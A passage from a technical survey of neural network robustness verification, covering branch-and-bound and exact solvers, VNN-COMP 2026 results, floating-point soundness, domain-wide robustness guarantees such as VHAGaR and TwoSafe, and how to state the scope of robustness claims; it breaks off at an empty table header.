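When a relaxation is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem. The quadrotor verifier based on Taylor models cut the set of inputs into smaller boxes, which is hopeless for images. Most verifiers for image classifiers split on neurons instead. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure:

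1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two subproblems, one in which it is on and one in which it is off.
3. Bound the margin in each subproblem, discard those with a positive bound and split the rest again.
4. Stop when no subproblem is left, which proves the guarantee, or when a subproblem contains a real counterexample.

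Interval propagation failed on the example network at ε = 0.2, and one split repairs it. If the second neuron is off, x lies between −0.2 and 0.1, and the lower bound is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is on, x lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower bound is

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.05

Both are positive, so the guarantee holds. At ε = 0.21, intervals give a lower bound of −0.05 for the second case, which is too low to prove the guarantee. But no neuron in that case is still undecided, so the margin is exactly 2 − 9.5x, and its minimum is 0.005. At ε = 0.22, the same formula gives a margin of −0.09 at x = 0.22, which is a real counterexample.

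Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program finds the exact minimum, so the procedure is complete, given enough time. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers.

The lower bound usually rises with each split along a branch of the tree, so the verifier can save time by estimating from the rate of increase how many more splits it needs and making them all at once. The rise is not guaranteed, because a verifier that chooses new slopes after each split may choose worse ones. In one of the five networks, the bound rose without interruption along only 72 per cent of the branches, compared with at least 97 per cent in the others. On 500 verification problems, the method reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

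### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

A second family of complete verifiers hands the whole network to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program can describe an undecided neuron with input z and output y by introducing a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver minimises the margin over all inputs in the ball and all values of the switches. If s can take fractional values, the four conditions reduce to the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 and the upper line of linear relaxation. Most solvers for such programs start with this easier version and then branch on s, so the two families have much in common.

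A satisfiability solver works with logical statements instead. For each neuron, it receives the statement "either z is at least 0 and y = z, or z is below 0 and y = 0". It also receives the conditions that the input lies in the ball and that the margin is negative, and it searches for values that satisfy all the statements at once. If there are none, the ball contains no harmful input. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the aircraft networks, is a solver of this kind and extends the simplex method for linear programming.

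Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. The idea is to build a network that checks a logical formula. Let each input stand for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

which is 0 if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second expression, x − ReLU(2x − 1), detects them. It is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can decide whether some input makes every clause 1 and every detector 0 has decided whether the formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, by contrast, since one forward pass is enough.

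The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, tests its entrants with the same kind of construction. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks built from random formulas, half of which are satisfiable, so the organisers know every correct answer in advance.

### What "unknown" means

An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its bound is not positive and it has no counterexample. For the example network, interval propagation returns "unknown" both at ε = 0.2, where the guarantee is true, and at ε = 0.22, where it is false. The size of the negative bound doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because it depends on both how robust the network is and how loose the method is.

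Complete verifiers also return "unknown" in practice, because users set a time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows how this can affect a search for the pixels responsible for a decision. The procedure starts with every pixel fixed and tries freeing one more at a time, and the verifier checks whether the decision is still guaranteed. If it is, the pixel stays free to change; otherwise it becomes part of the explanation. If a timeout counts as a failure, a pixel can therefore end up in the explanation even though freeing it would not have changed the decision.

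On an MNIST classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs, the older version of this procedure also included every pixel whose query timed out, so the explanation covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues list such pixels separately and leave them free in later queries. Few pixels then had real counterexamples, and these showed how one digit could turn into another.

### Training for a proof

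Li and colleagues note that for ordinarily trained networks, verifiers tend to either run too long or return trivial bounds. Certified training changes the network so that the bounds become useful. It lowers the loss computed from the worst scores that a relaxation allows, rather than the loss at the original image. The relaxation is usually interval propagation because it takes little compute.

This can also penalise a network because the method's bounds are loose. In the example network at ε = 0.2, the interval bound becomes positive if training reduces the weight of the second neuron from 10 to below 9. The network was already robust at this budget, so the change only makes that robustness provable by intervals.

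The competition report includes six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss under an attack with the loss from interval bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed them as a benchmark, gave the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
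| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The loss of accuracy is large at the usual budget of 8/255. The standard network classifies 57.19 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent for a leading RobustBench network whose robustness nobody has proved. Even if every timed-out image were robust, the standard network's robust accuracy would be at most 36.8 per cent, so its certified accuracy is low because of the network itself, not because of a failure to verify it.

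At 2/255 the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may well be more robust. Counting every timeout as robust gives upper limits of 72.6 per cent for the standard network and 74.6 per cent for the wide one.

### How far the tools reach

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved instances.

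SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, runs a PGD attack and then linear relaxation, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Attacks are therefore enough to refute most of the false properties in the competition, but proving most of the true ones requires tighter bounds or splitting.

The share of solved instances varies a good deal between benchmarks. These are the winner's results on four of them:

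| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

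The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks here, but only five of their inputs vary, and the winner solved all but one instance. On a benchmark drawn from the six certified classifiers, it solved only 38 of 60. The ACAS Xu problems once took between seconds and days each, but three tools now solve all 186 within 116 seconds each.

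The competition's largest image classifier is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, though some of its instances allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 are much smaller, with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their budget is 1/255.

The 94 per cent does not estimate the share of practical problems that verifiers can solve, because the teams that propose benchmarks choose the networks, budgets and time limits, and often filter the instances. For example, the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain linear relaxation can certify, while the certified-training benchmark deliberately includes some on which the winner had previously timed out.

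### Many balls together

Network designers usually want results for a whole test set, but most verifiers start afresh for every image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a complete verifier that checks the balls around several images in one calculation. Combining the balls at the input would not work, because even similar images are far apart compared with the radius of the balls, so a set containing all the balls would also contain many irrelevant images.

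Images of the same class become more alike in deeper layers. BaVerLy therefore processes each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then joins balls whose original images activate similar sets of neurons into a batch. It encodes the rest of the network as one mixed-integer program. A successful proof covers every ball in the batch. If the proof fails, the solver identifies one ball that may not be robust, and BaVerLy analyses it separately while continuing with the others.

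Larger batches save more work but can leave more neurons undecided, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. BaVerLy learns a suitable batch size as it runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting a 24-hour analysis to 6 hours.

### The proved network and the running network

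Like the Lipschitz certificates, all these proofs assume exact real numbers, while a computer's floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits. Because of the rounding, the result can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, with rounding downwards,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has, so rounding drops the 1. Each neuron adds hundreds or thousands of products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order on another machine or in another run on the same machine.

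Some verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up so that their ranges contain the real-number result. *No Soundness in the Real World*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, calls this theoretical soundness. A verifier is practically sound if its ranges also contain whatever the deployed program computes, for every order in which the program might do the arithmetic. Theoretical soundness does not guarantee this, and the paper found that none of the verifiers it tested was practically sound.

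One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and makes rounding errors easier to limit. Even so, a proof for one deployment may not carry over to different hardware or a new software version.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample outside the ball. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and evaluated them with one fixed version of the software. If the outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

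Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for false proofs with networks whose known counterexamples are hard to find with standard attacks. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

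## Guarantees for the whole input domain

The standard CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition has a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent at a radius of 8/255. This result consists of 3,549 separate proofs, each covering the ball around one test image. Together, these balls fill at most one part in 10^3690 of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, but it also includes every photograph the network will be given.

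If new photographs resemble the test set, 35 per cent of them, give or take a percentage point, should also have a ball guarantee, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Verifying each photograph as it arrives would show this, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that verifiers need noticeable time for a single ball. They look instead for a guarantee that covers all inputs at once.

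### Why some inputs always flip

The obvious domain-wide guarantee is

for every x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(x′)

On a connected domain, a network can guarantee the same class for any two inputs within ε of each other only if it gives every input the same class. If two inputs have different classes, a sequence of inputs in the domain connects them in steps no longer than ε. At least one step must change the class, and the two inputs in that step violate the guarantee. In the example network, a sequence from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05 changes class between 0.2 and 0.25.

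*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the same result along the straight line between two inputs. The argument doesn't require continuous scores, only a chain of small steps inside the domain, so it also works for digital images. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level at a time turns any image into any other, so there are two images that differ by a single level in a single value and get different classes.

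The argument fails if the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart. The MNIST test images are such a domain, because the closest two are 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A network can therefore be robust at every test image, but not at every image between them.

### Limiting the change in the scores

Katz and colleagues' version avoids the problem by requiring only that no score changes by more than δ when the input changes by at most ε. This suits a network that outputs a quantity. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

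If no score of a classifier moves by more than δ, the winning class's margin shrinks by at most 2δ, so every input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small change in the scores can still change the class, which is true for inputs near the boundary.

In the example network at ε = 0.05, the score of class B can move by up to 0.5, so this rule protects inputs with a margin above 1. The rule is stricter than necessary because it assumes the score of A could also fall by 0.5, although that score never moves by more than 0.025.

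### Asking only about confident predictions

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen put the condition on the margin directly. Apart from how they treat ties, their guarantee for a class with margin f is

for every x with f(x) ≥ δ, and every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) ≥ 0

The goal is to find the smallest threshold δ such that the decision is stable for every input whose absolute margin is at least δ. In the example network at ε = 0.05, the decision can flip only for inputs within 0.05 of the boundary at 0.2105. The margin falls by 9.5 per unit there, so these inputs have margins between −0.475 and 0.475. The decision is stable for all other inputs, including those on the flat shelf, where the margin is 0.5. It is therefore stable for every input whose absolute margin is at least 0.475.

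A larger budget makes the guarantee empty for class A. At ε = 0.12, a perturbation can change the predicted class of x = 0.1, since 0.22 is past the boundary. The margin at x = 0.1 is 1.05, the highest in class A, so a valid threshold has to be above 1.05 and no input of class A meets it. The guarantee no longer covers even inputs such as x = −0.9, which are far from the boundary.

Athavale and colleagues measure confidence as a probability. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by dividing e^(s_j) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, and conf(x) is the probability of the predicted class. Their earlier definition, from 2024, is asymmetric because only one of the two inputs has to be confident:

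if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

The symmetric version, which is new in their 2026 paper, makes a demand only when both predictions are confident:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′)

Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95 per cent confidence but, after a small change to the image, classifies it as a cat with 60 per cent confidence. With τ = 0.8, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric version, though weaker, is enough if a person reviews every prediction below the threshold.

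With two classes, confidence exceeds τ exactly when the absolute margin exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For the example network at ε = 0.05, the asymmetric version holds once the margin reaches 0.475, a confidence of about 62 per cent. The symmetric version needs half that margin, 0.2375, a confidence of about 56 per cent. If two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary both exceed this margin, they are more than 0.05 apart.

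With a fixed τ, both versions of the guarantee can hold without protecting any input. Dividing all the scores by 10 changes no decision but brings every probability closer to an even split. On the domain from −1 to 1, the example network would then have no prediction above 70 per cent, so both guarantees would hold at τ = 0.7 for any budget. A confidence guarantee therefore needs evidence that real inputs reach the threshold.

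### Refusing to answer

Leino and colleagues build the threshold into the classifier itself. In the design they proposed in 2021, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, the classifier F can answer "reject" instead of naming a class. The guarantee becomes

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = reject, or F(x′) = reject

If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin over the whole domain, rejecting every input whose absolute margin is below Lε guarantees global robustness. For the example network, Lε is 9.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, so this rule rejects the inputs between 0.1605 and 0.2605, which are 5 per cent of the domain from −1 to 1. Moving from A to B in small steps now requires landing on rejected inputs.

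A threshold of Lε/2 would be enough for the guarantee as written, but the full Lε also guarantees that the original network predicts the same class throughout the ε-ball around each accepted input. An attacker with budget ε can still push an input into the rejected zone, but cannot move it from one accepted class to another.

### Two runs of one network

A single input in the ball can disprove a ball guarantee, but disproving a domain-wide guarantee takes a pair of inputs, neither of which violates it alone. Computer scientists call a domain-wide requirement of this kind a 2-safety property because any violation consists of two runs of the same program.

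The usual way to check a global guarantee is to feed x and x′ to two copies of the network and treat the copies as one larger network. But bounding each copy separately ignores how close x and x′ are. On the domain from −1 to 1, interval propagation bounds the example network's margin between −8.5 and 1.5 in each copy, so these bounds allow the two margins to differ by as much as 10. At ε = 0.05, they actually differ by at most 0.475.

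### Searching for the most confident input that flips

VHAGaR, the verifier of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, encodes both copies as one mixed-integer program. Their guarantee begins with "for every x", which such a program cannot express directly, so they turn the question round and ask for the most confident input that can still flip:

maximise f(x), subject to ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≤ 0

In the example network at ε = 0.05, the solution is x = 0.1605, with a margin of 0.475. The smallest safe threshold lies just above that margin. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a lower bound from the best pair found so far and an upper bound above which it has proved that no pair exists.

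Every ReLU now needs two on-off switches, one per copy, so the number of combinations is squared. VHAGaR reduces the search in two ways. First, it looks for relations between the copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, for example, every neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same state in both copies and needs only one switch. Second, it runs an attack before the exact search, starting from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins. The attack changes the inputs themselves to raise their margins while keeping a harmful perturbation possible. Its best result gives the solver a first lower bound, and switches that agree in more than 95 per cent of the successful pairs serve as hints.

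Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen gave the solver three hours for each pair of original and target class. The thresholds below are averages, expressed as percentages of the largest margin the network can produce on any input. The next column gives the largest margin of any image in the dataset on the same scale.

| Network | Perturbation | Threshold | Largest in dataset | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
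| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 |

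If the threshold is higher than the largest margin in the dataset, the guarantee covers few real images, if any. This happens for the adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.1 and for the rotation. At a budget of 0.05, the largest MNIST network has a threshold of 25 per cent, so the guarantee covers the images it classifies more confidently.

The thresholds are high partly because the search includes meaningless inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones. For the largest MNIST network at 0.05, checking 70,000 dataset images one by one found flips only up to 12 per cent of the maximum margin, less than half of what VHAGaR found.

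VHAGaR was 130 times as fast as Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. In all the listed comparisons on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marabou's upper bound was higher than any margin the network can produce, so the bound gave no guarantee.

A threshold can also depend on the target class. For one MNIST network, an image of a 5 needs a margin of about 13 to guarantee that a black 5 × 5 square in the centre won't change its classification to 0, but only about 2 to guarantee that the square won't change it to 4.

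### Bounding the difference between the copies

Other verifiers compute a range for the difference between the copies at every neuron. Let D be the difference between a ReLU's two inputs and d the difference between its two outputs. If D is positive, d lies between 0 and D, and if D is negative, d lies between D and 0. When D can range from −a to a, two straight lines enclose both cases:

(D − a)/2 ≤ d ≤ (D + a)/2

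On the domain from −1 to 1, the first neuron of the example network is always active, so the margins of the two copies differ by 0.5D − 10d. With a = 0.05, the lines give an exact bound of 0.475 on this difference in either direction.

In deeper networks the lines are often too loose. When D is zero, for instance, the outputs must be equal, but the lines allow them to differ by a/2. SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, therefore applies branch and bound to the differences. It picks a neuron and treats positive and negative D as separate subproblems, which removes the impossible values around zero. It chooses the neuron by using a dual form of the relaxed problem to estimate which split would tighten the final bound most.

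An ordinary split fixes a neuron as on or off, which makes it linear, but knowing only that D is positive leaves d anywhere between 0 and D. SABRE is therefore sound but not complete. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems with aircraft, digit, photograph and traffic-sign networks, and report that it solved more problems than methods that split individual neurons, and solved them faster.

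### Differential zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues also bound the difference, but they describe sets of inputs and neuron values by zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. Two quantities that use the same coefficient vary together.

The difficulty is to describe two inputs that can be anywhere in the domain but never far apart. If x and x′ share all their coefficients, they are always equal and the proof misses every perturbation. If they share none, the verifier forgets that they are close. The solution is to share most of the movement and leave a little independent. For the domain from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this gives

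x = 0.975e₁ + 0.025e₂
x′ = 0.975e₁ + 0.025e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the coefficients. Each input can reach both ends of the domain, and the difference, 0.025e₂ − 0.025e₃, never exceeds 0.05. Athavale and colleagues proved, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that this form covers all the allowed pairs and no others.

The tool TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each of the two network copies and one for their difference. At the output, it uses a linear program to check, for every pair of different classes, whether the first copy could confidently predict one while the second predicts the other. If the check rules this out for every pair, the guarantee holds.

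When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a coefficient instead of the domain, because cutting the domain can produce a false proof. If we cut the domain of the example network at 0.2105, each half contains only one class and looks robust, because every pair that flips has one point on each side of the cut. Splitting a coefficient's range produces pieces that overlap slightly, so no pair is left out.

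### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested three sizeable networks with a time limit of two hours. One classifies particles at CERN from 16 inputs, using two layers of 40 ReLUs. Another is an ACAS Xu aircraft network with six layers of 50 ReLUs. The third has 500 ReLUs and recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor measurements.

| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
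|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.7 | time-out | time-out |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | time-out | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.6 | time-out | proved, 6,914 s |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| Aircraft | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
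| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.8 | time-out | time-out |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | time-out | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7 s |

The counterexample for the activity network also disproves the asymmetric version, because two nearby inputs with different confident predictions violate both versions. TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking the asymmetric version.

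The strongest result is for the activity network, where the guarantee covers the full range of all 561 inputs. TwoSafe needed no splits in any of the proofs for this network. Its training penalised large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The budget of 0.01 is small, only 1/200 of each sensor's range.

The aircraft result is much weaker than it looks. It covers only part of the domain, in which three of the five inputs vary by no more than 0.08. TwoSafe also found no input there that reaches the confidence threshold, though it found one for each of the other networks. Confident inputs may still exist, because TwoSafe checked only the centres of its zonotopes, but the proof may also apply to no inputs. This proof was also the hardest to obtain, requiring up to 168,798 splits.

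Athavale and colleagues compare their 500 ReLUs with the limit of 15 for their own 2024 method, which uses Marabou and ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples on all three networks. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons in 2024, with a threshold on the margin instead of the probability and a budget of 0.05. Progress since then is therefore smaller than the comparison with 15 suggests, at least for the asymmetric version.

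### The case against robustness claims

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much broader conclusion from the boundary argument, that robustness cannot be certified at all. Some step always changes the class, so every classifier that uses more than one class has inputs at which even a ball guarantee fails, however small ε is. They also conclude that the verification competition reaches wrong results when it tests balls around sampled images and reports a network as robust.

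They illustrate this with a linear classifier trained on five numbers, whose boundary is at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so testing only the training points would suggest that the classifier is robust for any ε below 0.0054, but at the boundary it isn't robust for any ε.

The example refutes the claim that the classifier is robust everywhere, but the guarantee at 0.7 remains true because it concerns only that point. Similarly, the example network is robust at x = 0 for ε = 0.2, whatever happens at x = 0.21. The competition's results also concern particular balls, and they become wrong only when someone shortens them to "this network is robust".

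The claim about certification depends on how one reads a definition in Cohen and colleagues' paper on randomized smoothing. They call a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily obtain a guarantee around any input. Izza and Marques-Silva take this to require the same ε for all inputs. Under the more natural reading, each input has its own radius, which shrinks towards zero near the decision boundary. Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates work this way.

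The boundary argument also doesn't rule out guarantees that use confidence thresholds or rejection, because these exempt the inputs where the class changes. Izza and Marques-Silva mention rejection but regard it as a change to how people train classifiers rather than a way to assess existing ones.

Their point about unseen inputs is harder to answer. They object to restricting the claim to realistic inputs because a distribution inferred from a tiny part of the domain may be wrong, and an unlikely input is still possible. Explicit rules that exclude impossible inputs, such as an age that contradicts another entry in a person's record, would avoid this problem. They leave such rules to future work, and nobody knows how to write them for photographs.

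In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva called the usual experiments "misguided" and certification "futile". They softened their wording in the 2025 conference version, calling the experiments "inconclusive" and saying that certification "can be ineffective", which is easier to defend.

### The chance that random noise changes the decision

Some researchers replace "no perturbation" with "almost no perturbation". Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, defines the local robustness of a network at x as

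P[ class(x + ξ) = class(x) ]

where ξ is a random change of fixed Euclidean length r, with every direction equally likely.

This probability can be close to 1 even when a harmful change exists. If we add uniform noise between −0.22 and 0.22 to x = 0 in the example network, the decision stays the same 97.8 per cent of the time. An attacker who chooses the change can flip the decision every time by moving x far enough to the right.

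With many inputs, the gap becomes enormous. Kůrková first considers a classifier with a single flat boundary at distance a from x. If a is no greater than r, the chance that the noise changes the decision is at most

e^(−a²d / 2r²)

where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.5 and a boundary only 0.1 away, this is about 2 in 10²⁷. A deliberate change of length 0.1 reaches the boundary, and anything slightly longer in the same direction crosses it.

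Most of a random change cancels out, so it typically moves the input only r/√d, or about 0.009, towards the boundary. Reaching the boundary would take 11 times that. Kůrková relates this to an early conjecture that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every image.

For deep ReLU networks, she shows that the class is constant on convex pieces of the input space, each with at most n flat faces, where n is the number of neurons. Adding up the chance of crossing each face gives a bound of n times the expression above, where a is now the distance to the nearest face. But many of these faces are edges of linear regions where the class doesn't change. For the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues studied, the median distance to such an edge was 0.0006. With 784 inputs and r = 0.3, the exponential is about 0.998. Multiplying it by the number of neurons gives a probability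 bound above 1, which is useless.

Testing can also estimate the probability that a random change flips the decision. Suppose 100,000 random changes of length 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 image all leave the decision unchanged. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a flip is then below 0.003 per cent. Even if the boundary is flat, this shows only that it is at least 0.036 from the image, about 7 per cent of the distance tested. Otherwise, all 100,000 tests could miss a thin spike of another class that comes arbitrarily close to the image.

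Whether the flip probability is the right measure depends on where the perturbation comes from. Electrical noise in a sensor isn't aimed in the worst direction, so a flip probability of 2 in 10²⁷ would be more than adequate, provided the real noise resembles the noise in the calculation. The same probability offers no protection against someone who can compute a gradient and use it to choose the perturbation.

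## How researchers state the scope of a robustness claim

Random tests, failed attacks and proofs support very different claims, and readers can tell these claims apart only if researchers say exactly what holds.

### What a complete claim names

- The object: which network, with which weights, and whether the claim concerns exact real numbers or the program that runs on a computer. In randomized smoothing, the object is the vote over noisy copies, not the base classifier.
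- The property: what has to stay the same. It can be the predicted class, the correct class, the scores or the loss.
- The inputs covered: one image, a list of test images or a whole domain.
- The allowed changes: a norm and a budget, or another set, such as rotations of up to 10 degrees.
- The quantifier: whether the property holds for every allowed change, for most of them under a stated distribution, or only for the ones somebody tried.
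- The assumptions: for example, that the verifier has no programming errors, or that a bound on curvature is correct.

A complete claim about the example network is that, in exact arithmetic, it predicts class A for every x within 0.2 of zero. With a budget of 0.22 this claim is false, but the network still predicts class A for 97.8 per cent of x, chosen uniformly within that budget.

### Two claims written out

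Take the sentence "this CIFAR-10 classifier has 35 per cent certified robustness". The network is the standard one with certified training from the 2026 verification competition, and the full claim is:

"For 3,549 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, α,β-CROWN proved that this network assigns the correct class to every image within ℓ∞ distance 8/255 of the test image. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and an error-free verifier."

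Now take "this classifier is 75 per cent robust", said of the leading RobustBench network. Written out, it becomes:

"For 75.28 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, this network classifies the original correctly and none of the four attacks in AutoAttack found a misclassified image within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from it."

The full version of the first sentence covers every image in the ball, while that of the second covers only the images that the attacks tried. The short versions omit this difference, so they seem to report the same quantity for two networks. The first percentage is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so subtracting them does not measure how much more robust the second network is.

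### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) combines a derivation from gradients, estimates of Lipschitz constants and attacks. It is a good test case because these three kinds of evidence support claims of different scope.

In a transformer, an attention map is a table of weights that determines how much each token takes from every other token. Differential Attention, which other researchers introduced for language models, computes two maps, A₁ and A₂, and outputs

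(A₁ − λA₂)V

where V holds the information that the tokens pass on and λ is the subtraction weight. The idea comes from noise cancellation in signal processing. If both maps give some weight to an irrelevant token, the subtraction removes much of it. This reduced made-up content in summaries and answers to questions, so one might expect it to protect against adversarial noise too.

Takahashi and colleagues argue that it can do the opposite. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to a change in the input, and θ the angle between them. The gradient of the difference is g₁ − λg₂, and its squared length is

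‖g₁ − λg₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ cos θ

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and λ is 0.8, its usual starting value. If they point the same way, the combined gradient has length 0.2, and the effect of a small disturbance mostly cancels. If they point in opposite directions, the length is 1.8. According to the paper, training encourages opposite gradients because the subtraction sharpens the output most when one map rises where the other falls.

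They call the case cos θ < 0 negative gradient alignment and treat it as the cause of the fragility. But even perpendicular gradients give a length of 1.28, and with these numbers the subtraction increases sensitivity whenever cos θ is below 0.4. They measured how often the cosine is negative, which here leaves out the harmful cases where it is at least 0 but below 0.4.

The formula gives the sensitivity of the difference relative to that of A₁, which is one part of it. A comparison with standard attention also requires γ, the length of g₁ divided by the length of the gradient in a separately trained standard network. If γ were 0.5, Differential Attention would be 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as sensitive as standard attention, even with exactly opposite gradients. The formula therefore shows how Differential Attention could be more sensitive, but measurements are needed to confirm it.

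### Results for different weights and depths

Takahashi and colleagues trained small vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They measured attack success as the share of attacks that changed the network's prediction. For networks with one attention layer on CIFAR-10, they varied the initial value of λ, which training then adjusts. The last column gives the ratio of the combined gradient's length to the length of g₁, assuming that g₁ and g₂ have equal lengths and opposite directions and that λ keeps its initial value.

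| Initial λ | Attack success at 1/255 | Length relative to g₁ |
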